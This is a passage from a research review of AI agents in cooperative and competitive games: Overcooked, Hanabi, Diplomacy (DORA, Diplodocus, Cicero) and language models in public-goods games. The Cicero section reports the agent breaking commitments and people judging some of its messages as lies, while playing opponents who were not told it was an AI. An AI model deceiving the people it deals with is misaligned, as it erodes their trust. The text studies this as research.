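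The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They used these games to build models of human play by behaviour cloning, which means training a program to predict a person's next move from the state of the kitchen. They split the recordings in half to make two models, one to train agents with and the other to stand in for people in simulated tests.

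They then compared three agents, all of which learned to maximise the score. The self-play agent trained with itself, and the population agent came from a group of three that trained together. The human-aware agent trained with the cloned human, though in most kitchens it started with self-play. In simulation, the self-play and population agents scored very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the stand-in human. The human-aware agent did far better than the other two with the stand-in.

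To test the agents with real people, the researchers recruited 60 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two kinds of team in the remaining two. Across all the kitchens, they outscored teams with the self-play agent (p = .01) and teams with the population agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, they also outscored pairs of people.

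In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It would wait for its human partner to collect the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other one. In Coordination Ring, it kept walking into people until they gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

The lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agent's habits and worked around them, which the cloned human couldn't do. The result also depends partly on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people just watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. When they included the uncooperative games, the lead narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

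Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each agent's play predicted people's next moves. The cloned models did fairly well, while the self-play and population agents did poorly. On this evidence, self-play produced a weak partner and a poor model of human behaviour.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The human-aware agent may have done better because it trained in a wider range of situations, rather than because it learned how people play. A cloned human plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so its training partner would have exposed it to more variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

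Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind got better results with no human data in training (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different habits. They saved a copy of each agent untrained, half-trained and fully trained, which gave them a pool of 96 partners. Then they trained a new agent to score as well as possible with the whole pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

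If *J*(π, ρ) is the expected score when an agent π plays with a partner ρ, the methods differ only in the partner:

| Training method | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | *J*(π, π) |
| Training with a cloned human *h* | *J*(π, *h*) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | the average of *J*(π, ρ) over every ρ in the pool |

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned ten cents for every soup delivered. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32, or an agent trained with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the last (p = .047).

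The agent needed practice with partners who were bad at the game, as well as with fully trained agents that had different habits. When it played with a simulated human, the team made 10.6 deliveries a game if the agent had trained with the full pool, but only 4.7 if it had trained with just the 32 fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Leaving out the weaker partners also lowered scores with real people.

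Human data could still be useful despite this result. Strouse and colleagues used behavioural cloning to model the human partner from 12,000 time steps of play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 for Carroll and colleagues, and a better human model might have closed the gap. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

The winning agent behaved only partly like a person. It divided its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But unlike people, who spent little of their time moving, it moved more than any other agent in four of the five kitchens. It was a better partner than the agent trained on human play, though it was not trained to copy people.

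### Unfamiliar positions and private codes

Varied partners could help because they put an agent in unfamiliar positions or because they follow different conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They trained ten self-play agents for each of the original kitchens and paired each agent with the others. They then repeated the training, but started each game from a position that had come up when two of the agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself.

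| Kitchen | With a copy | With the other agents | With the other agents, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions rather than clashing conventions. The large gains in the last three kitchens support this conclusion, but each retrained agent still scored more with a copy of itself than with the other retrained agents, by 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit.

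These tests involved no people, and agents that cope with one another may still struggle with a human. When Gessler and colleagues themselves tried the agents from the 2019 study, they could confuse them just by leaving plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. Some agents stood in corners, while others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

The team then made a harder version of the game in which some cooks can't see which recipe to make. Self-play agents invented private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen, where partners had to work out a code as they played, self-play agents scored 194 with a copy of themselves and −30 with the others, because wrong dishes lose points. Varied starts raised the score with the others only to −12. Fictitious Co-Play scored 23 with the others, which is still poor, and only 95 with a copy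 of itself. Its pool of partners was fairly small, so a larger one might help. Still, varied partners were far less effective once players had to agree on what a signal meant.

### Human teammates in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends on such signals. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If Ann points out Ben's only red card, he may infer that she wants him to play it.

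Self-play agents develop their own codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents in the card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected average scores from earlier studies, including these:

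| Agent | With a copy | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX, trained by self-play | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play, trained to avoid private codes | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI, hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

Other-Play swaps the colour labels between partners during training, so a code that relies on "red" having a special meaning no longer earns points. The hand-written agent did about as well with people as Other-Play did, despite scoring only about half as much when paired with a copy of itself. The studies used different conditions, so small differences in score mean little.

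Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. The players didn't know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. But the players rated the two agents very differently. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did.

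Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did much worse with it. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes a partner who has also trained to play with strangers. People learn Hanabi differently, often by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing the game afterwards. Other-Play was rewarded only for points, so its training encouraged understandable moves only where they helped the score.

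### Work with people since 2025

Newer experiments confirm that people don't always prefer the agents that score highest. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested Hanabi agents with 241 people. The final score was a worse predictor of which agents people liked than other measures, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. This much larger study gives some support to Siu and colleagues' concern that designers pay too much attention to the score.

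Score and preference mostly agreed in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), an Overcooked experiment that compared a standard self-play agent with one trained by behaviour shaping, a method that lets designers adjust how an agent plays. The adjustable agent did better on both measures in every kitchen but one. Self-play was therefore still doing worse than alternatives six years after the first study.

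Training with imperfect partners also continues to help. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with a range of suboptimal partners coordinated well with 40 human players. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to people's uneven experience with the game. If so, a lower score with people doesn't by itself mean that the agent adapted badly.

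*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed Overcooked teams over several games. Pairs of people improved as they worked out shared strategies, while teams of a person and an AI stayed at about the same level. People with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, though this made no visible difference to the score. The flat scores might mean the partners learned little from each other, but a team whose agent already plays well also has less room to improve.

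### Maximisation or the choice of partners?

In the original Overcooked game, the evidence suggests that some agents worked poorly with people because they were trained with too narrow a range of partners. The self-play, human-aware and Fictitious Co-Play agents all maximise the same score, yet some work much better with people than others. Expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to assume that its partner is a copy of itself. In the left-or-right game, an agent that knew Ben slipped half the time would maximise its expected payoff by going right. The 2019 experiment therefore doesn't prove that payoff maximisers can't cooperate with people.

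The defence has limits, because someone still has to choose the partners and the payoff. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Azaria (2022), in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, objects that researchers too often assume people's goals are either identical to the agent's or exactly opposed to them. He notes that even two people playing a competitive board game usually want to enjoy themselves. The Mechanical Turk users who spent their games getting in the agent's way also had a goal, though it was unrelated to making soup.

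A designer could give an agent points for being understandable or pleasant to play with, just as Fehr and Schmidt added terms for envy and guilt. But the designer would first have to find out what people like in a partner, and the Hanabi players' opinions would have been hard to guess from their scores.

Fictitious Co-Play also produces a good partner that may be a poor model of a person. Its agent moves far more than its human partners do, so it would be an odd choice for simulating a kitchen full of people.

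Human data seems hardest to replace when agents need to learn conventions. Training with a pool of artificial partners can prepare an agent for cooks who go clockwise and cooks who go anticlockwise, but it can't teach the agent which way people usually go or what they mean by a hint. Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy, where players must negotiate as well as move, dealt with this by keeping their agents' planning close to recorded human play.

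## Diplomacy: from self-play to imitation of human players

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each control a power, such as France or Turkey, and move armies and fleets around a map of 75 provinces. Thirty-four of the provinces have supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins.

All seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or carry an army across water. One unit usually can't drive out another by itself, so most attacks need support. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, which gives players a reason to form alliances. In the full game they negotiate in private before every turn, but no rule makes them keep their promises, and only one player can win outright.

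A Diplomacy player, unlike an Overcooked player, has to cooperate with people who may soon do better by attacking. Researchers often study a simpler version, "no-press" Diplomacy, which bans messages, so players have to signal through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

Many games end in a draw, so researchers commonly divide the points according to the square of each player's supply centres. If *Cᵢ* is the number that player *i* holds, the score is

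*Cᵢ*² / (*C₁*² + *C₂*² + … + *C₇*²)

If the players finish with 12, 8, 6, 5, 3, 0 and 0 centres, the leader holds about a third of the centres but gets 144/278 of the points, or 52 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

### Imitation, then search

A player can often choose from more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders in a single turn. An agent that starts with random moves will rarely find a good combination, so researchers first trained agents on records of human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) introduced DipNet, a neural network that learned to predict people's orders. The team also trained one version further through self-play. This version's support for other players' units was effective 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.2 per cent for the version that only imitated people.

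*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the self-play version of DipNet did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tried a form of self-play that drifted less from human conventions. The resulting agent was stronger than agents trained purely by imitation but weaker than agents that planned ahead during the game.

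SearchBot, one of those planning agents, used an imitation network to list likely orders for every player, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and searched one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that SearchBot had an average score of 26.6 per cent in anonymous games against people on a popular Diplomacy website. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players.

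### DORA, trained from scratch

SearchBot still relied on human games to suggest its moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human data. On each turn DORA approximated an equilibrium among a short list of promising orders, then used the result to improve its estimates of which orders and positions were good. It also tried small changes to the good orders to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

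The team first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and did well as France, the harder side. Over 26 games it averaged 78 per cent, after a statistical correction for luck. (It was not unbeatable. An agent trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses scored 90.5 per cent against it.)

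The seven-player results were very different. Each game had one agent playing against six copies of another, and the score reported is the lone agent's. HumanDNVI-NPU, one of the agents in the table below, started from human games and then improved through self-play.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
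| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA fell short of an equal share against SearchBot, but SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. If DORA were simply a weak player, SearchBot should have beaten it easily. Even two DORAs from training runs that differed only in their random starting points did badly against each other.

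Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that seven-player Diplomacy has several equilibria with incompatible strategies. A support order does nothing unless it matches the move exactly, so if a German army moves to Burgundy while Italy supports it into Tyrolia, the support is wasted. Either plan would have worked if both players had expected it, but as in Overcooked, self-play doesn't teach an agent which plan people expect. In the two-player game there is nobody to cooperate with, so DORA could ignore human conventions and still win.

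### Staying close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) kept the search for high payoffs but added a penalty for departing from human play. Its method for Diplomacy is called piKL, where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The researchers first train an imitation policy τ, which estimates the probability τ(*a*) that a person in a given position would choose action *a*. The planner then looks for its own probabilities π(*a*) that maximise

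Σ π(*a*) · *v*(*a*) − *L* · Σ π(*a*) · log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

Here *v*(*a*) is the expected payoff of an action, given what the other players are likely to do. The second sum is the divergence from human play, which is zero if the planner copies people exactly. *L* sets the size of the penalty for diverging.

At the maximum, the planner can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. That requires *v*(*a*) − *L* · log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) to be the same for every action, which rearranges to

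π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*v*(*a*) / *L*)

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff.

Suppose Ben has an alliance with Ann. People in his position keep the alliance 80 per cent of the time and betray it 20 per cent of the time, but keeping it is worth 1 and betraying it is worth 2. With *L* = 1, keeping the alliance gets a weight of 0.8 × *e* = 2.17 and betrayal gets 0.2 × *e*² = 1.48. The probability of betrayal is 1.48 / (2.17 + 1.48), or about 0.40. Other values of *L* give very different results:

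| *L* | Probability of keeping the alliance | Probability of betraying it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The planner does almost exactly what people do at *L* = 10 and is close to a pure payoff maximiser at *L* = 0.1. As *L* falls, it starts betraying more often than not at about 0.72.

With *L* = 1, always betraying Ann gives a payoff of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39. Copying people exactly gives 1.2 with no penalty. The 60–40 mixture gives slightly more, about 1.30 after its penalty.

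In a real game the payoffs depend on the other players, so piKL repeats this calculation for every player, each time using the latest predictions of what the others will do. If the imitation policy treated all actions as equally likely, the formula would become the quantal response model from the bargaining experiments, with 1/*L* in place of λ. piKL adds information about which mistakes and habits are common among people.

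Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so useful values of *L* are small. At *L* = 0.1, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as imitation alone and scored about 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. At *L* = 0.001, it scored slightly more than search with no penalty and predicted people better. DORA's top choice matched the human one for only 29.1 per cent of orders. HumanDNVI-NPU, whose training started with human games, matched only 37.8 per cent. Starting with human data was not enough to keep the agent's choices close to people's, because self-play drew it away from that data.

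### Diplodocus against 62 people

Some people stick closely to familiar moves and others calculate more, so a single value of *L* can't describe them all. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values and built the method into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, treated each opponent as one of several types, with *L* between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with *L* = 0.0001. At that value, if one action is worth 0.001 more than another, its relative probability is multiplied by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Diplodocus therefore modelled other players as having human habits but came close to maximising its own payoff.

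The team entered two versions of Diplodocus in a no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. They also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to maximise its score against imitated humans. Each agent played 50 of the 200 games, always with six people. The players knew that every game included an AI, but not which player it was. The organisers paid the players by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

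| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating system that adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and the powers the player controlled. The margins are one standard error, and the team acknowledges that they are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than BRBot.

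Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. One described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless." The experts disagreed about which version to choose. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

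One expert thought DORA made no allowance for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack. Another expert noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Critics say selfish agents leave out these kinds of reactions.

### Cicero

Later in 2022, researchers at Meta extended this approach to the full game, in which players exchange messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes their agent, Cicero, which combined a planner with a language model. They started with a model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on messages from 40,408 human games.

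The planner worked out what Cicero and the player it was writing to might do, and the language model turned these planned moves into a message. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy to support the move. Filters then removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

Messages from other players also affected Cicero's plan. Its imitation policy used the conversation to predict each player's moves, and piKL adjusted these predictions according to what each player stood to gain. In one position, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce. In one version, England agreed, and Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85 per cent probability and began to withdraw its own forces. In another, England replied with hostility, and Cicero predicted an attack and kept its armies on the coast. In a third, England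 accepted but asked Cicero to leave two valuable provinces undefended, and Cicero pulled back its fleet but left its armies where they were.

Cicero based its messages on the moves it was planning at the time. But it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a truthful proposal could be out of date a few minutes later.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents, who were not told they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Only one player mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

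### Negotiation or tactics?

These results don't show whether Cicero won because it negotiated well or because it moved its units well. Diplodocus had scored about as much in games without messages, though against different people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with 24 new games, in which two to four people played and Cicero controlled the remaining powers. This time the players knew they faced an AI.

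Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This overstates its advantage, because Cicero filled 99 of the 168 player slots and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. But Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did, whichever country it played. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They then checked whether anyone switched to a move that another player had suggested.

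| Sender and receiver | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also broke commitments more often. The researchers' software detected broken commitments in 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another, but in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people. These figures are rough because about half of the messages the software flagged were false alarms.

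Even so, people marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They also admitted to lying in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero (273 lies) and about 2 per cent of their messages to each other (45 lies). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it held no grudges. By the end of a game, people were fairly good at telling which players were Cicero.

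The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers, but only three could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some only messages about moves, and some random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best type of message added just 0.2 compared with random messages, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

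Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy. The evidence favours this view, but the test of messages involved only copies of Cicero, which were hard to persuade. A silent Cicero might do worse among people, who could take its silence as a reason to attack. All the games with people also allowed only ten minutes for each round of negotiation, and longer talks might have given skilled negotiators more of an advantage.

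### Language models since Cicero

Newer agents rely more heavily on language models. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) describe Richelieu, a successor to Cicero that has a memory, plans over both short and long periods, and reflects on its play. They report that it outperformed Cicero.

*DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model for no-press Diplomacy. The model played alone against six copies of each opponent in a pool that included Cicero, and averaged 23.0 per cent. None of the agents used search, so Cicero played without an important part of its planning.

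Other researchers have tested general-purpose models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) first checks whether a model can play the game without negotiation, then has two to five agents play together. It scores players by the number of supply centres and regions they control. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. It improved the written description of the board until a fairly small model (24 billion parameters) could reliably finish a game. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately.

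General-purpose models can therefore play Diplomacy without the training on human games that Cicero had. They were still trained on a great deal of human writing, which may include discussions of Diplomacy, so unlike DORA, they don't start from nothing. A high score in a game between models also doesn't show that they play as people do, because DORA did very well among copies of itself without playing as people do.

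### What the hybrid means for the critique

DORA is good evidence for the narrow version of the critique. It learned to maximise its own score by playing against itself, but it was a mediocre player against people and predicted their moves poorly. More self-play would not obviously have helped, because the problem was which equilibrium it had learned.

BRBot is evidence to the contrary. It was a rational actor in the sense used here, since it maximised its own payoff with no penalty for behaving unlike a person. It still finished sixth because, like the human-aware agent in Overcooked, it had trained with imitated humans. However, two of the three experts rated its ability to cooperate as poor.

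Defenders of rational choice could also argue that piKL is a rational-actor model, since its penalty for departing from human play is one more term in a utility function, like Fehr and Schmidt's terms for envy and guilt. But those terms describe what people want, while an imitation policy only reproduces what people have done in Diplomacy, whatever their reasons. Cicero's developers had records of 125,261 games. In a social situation that nobody has recorded, piKL would have no human behaviour to stay close to.

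The payoff term helps to predict people. Jacob and colleagues used a similar method in chess, where adding search to an imitation model raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated around 1900. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. The gains are small, but they suggest that imitation alone missed some of people's planning. This is awkward for critics such as Leibo and colleagues, who reject maximisation as the basis of human choice. They could reply that people who play chess have accepted a norm of trying to win, which doesn't apply at dinner with a friend.

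The hybrid agents are weakest on loyalty and grudges. One expert complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning a partnership before it had paid off. Cicero's developers acknowledge that it didn't consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. It did use recent moves and conversations to predict what other people would do, so its predictions could reflect some human resentment after a betrayal. But Cicero used a smaller penalty for departing from human play when choosing its own moves than when predicting other people's, so human habits had less influence on how it treated its allies.

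## Language models in economic games

Cicero's developers trained its language model on messages from tens of thousands of human games. Most researchers who put language models into economic games do no such training. They describe the game in a prompt, ask a general-purpose model for its move and compare the answers with what people did. Many of the games come from the bargaining and public-goods experiments, so researchers already know how selfish players are predicted to act and how people acted. They can also test assistants and reasoning models under the same rules.

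### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members.

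In one of the groups, members could then reward or punish each other from a second allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent on a reward added 1 to the receiver's earnings, and each token spent on punishment removed 3. The other group had no sanctions, and its members kept the second allowance. Agents couldn't send messages, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't punish a particular agent for what it did in earlier rounds.

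In a group of *n* members, each contributed token returns 1.6/*n* tokens to the agent that gave it. With all seven agents in one group, that is 0.23 tokens, so the giver loses 0.77. If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the free rider earns 47.4 tokens and the others earn 27.4 each, leaving aside the second allowance. If all seven contribute everything, each earns 32. When each of the six contributors spends one token on punishment, the free rider's earnings drop to 29.4, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But the punishers get nothing back that round, so each would prefer to leave the punishment to another agent.

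In a single round, selfish agents would therefore contribute nothing and punish nobody, whichever group they joined. Each would end up with 40 tokens, including the second allowance, compared with 52 under full cooperation.

### How people played it

The design comes from an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives the details. The 84 participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. When all 12 were in the same group, a contributed token returned only 0.13 to the giver, so people had slightly more reason to free-ride than the agents did.

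Only 37 per cent of people chose the group with sanctions in the first round. At that stage, free riders earned 49.7 tokens on average in the group without sanctions but 30.2 in the group with them, where a minority of members contributed a lot and punished those who didn't. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and people switched. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined the group with sanctions and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while the few who remained in the other group contributed nothing.

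Sixty-three per cent of the people who moved to the group with sanctions started punishing immediately. A selfish player might join for the higher earnings and contribute to avoid punishment, but would leave the punishing to others. Across the experiment, people assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, and the ratio stayed fairly stable as they used fewer of both. Punished players tended to contribute more in the next round, while rewards had no clear effect. In a later version where people could reward but not punish, cooperation started fairly high but fell to a low level.

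In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. The results at the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, were weaker but in the same direction. The early reluctance to join the group with sanctions didn't recur, since more than half the participants at every laboratory chose it in the first round. Average last-round contributions in that group varied between laboratories, with 19.8 tokens in Zurich but only 10.7 in Valencia.

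### How the models played it

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the models with the human figures from 2006 and did not test any human participants themselves. They tested the models between January and March 2025, running most of them five times but o1-preview and o3-mini-high only once each. The first four models in the table are ordinary assistants and the rest are reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini appears three times because users can set how much reasoning it does.

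| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini-high | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini-medium | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
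| o3-mini-low | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare these averages with a human contribution of 18.3 tokens. But Gürerk reports 18.3 as the average only for people in the group with sanctions. Those outside it gave 2.9. If people had divided themselves between the groups as o1-mini's agents did, their overall average would be 0.28 × 18.3 + 0.72 × 2.9, or about 7.2 tokens, which is much closer to o1-mini's 5.39. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from which group the agents joined, rather than how they behaved once in it.

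Llama-3.3-70B's average looks very human, but its agents reached it differently. Over five runs of 15 rounds, the seven agents chose the group with sanctions 523 times out of 525 (99.6 per cent). They never had to learn the benefit of sanctions, unlike most people in the original experiment.

The agents also seem to have responded little to the incentives. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made each punishment token remove 1 token instead of 3, Llama's agents still contributed 18.8. With multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5, they contributed 18.7 and 18.8. Each figure comes from a single run, but all three are similar. Fehr and Gächter's students, by contrast, gave far less when they couldn't punish one another.

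The low ratio of punishments to rewards mostly reflects how freely Llama's agents handed out rewards. A reward leaves the group's total earnings unchanged, while a punishment token destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Without punishment, Llama's contributions would have earned each agent 40 + 0.6 × 18.71 = 51.2 tokens a round. The agents actually earned 46.8, and the 4.4-token difference amounts to roughly one punishment token per agent per round.

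GPT-4o is a clearer case of an assistant reluctant to punish. The same calculation gives only about 0.04 punishment tokens per agent per round, even though its agents contributed fewer than 15 tokens in almost half of their choices, which would have given people many occasions to punish. GPT-4o's agents kept up their contributions with rewards and almost no punishment, whereas rewards alone did not keep people cooperating in Gürerk's later version.

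### Are the reasoning models free riders?

o1-mini best fits the term "free-riders" in the paper's title. Its agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in more than two-thirds of their choices, and their contributions fell towards zero as the game went on. They earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

The other reasoning models are harder to describe as selfish. On the low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini mostly contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, which is neither a best response in a single round nor how people play. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low setting to 12.6 on the high one, although the high-setting figure comes from a single run in which contributions swung up and down.

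Even o1-mini isn't a perfect rational actor. It used some punishment, which gains a selfish agent nothing within the round. The prompts included the current round's number but not the total number of rounds, and selfish players who expect enough future rounds can earn more by cooperating. In the human experiment, a payoff maximiser would have switched to the group with sanctions after a few rounds, because that group had begun to pay more.

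That happened only because some people were willing to punish at a loss while the group was still unprofitable. Gürerk estimates that they made up at least 15 per cent of the participants. Seven copies of the same model may include no agents like this, in which case the group with sanctions never becomes worth joining. For o1-mini, the lack of variety among agents could matter as much as each agent's selfishness.

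The agents also explained their decisions. One Llama agent wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong within a single round, because each token returns only 0.23 to the agent, though the agent also cited its influence on later rewards and punishments. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly concluded that contributing nothing would earn it the most that round.

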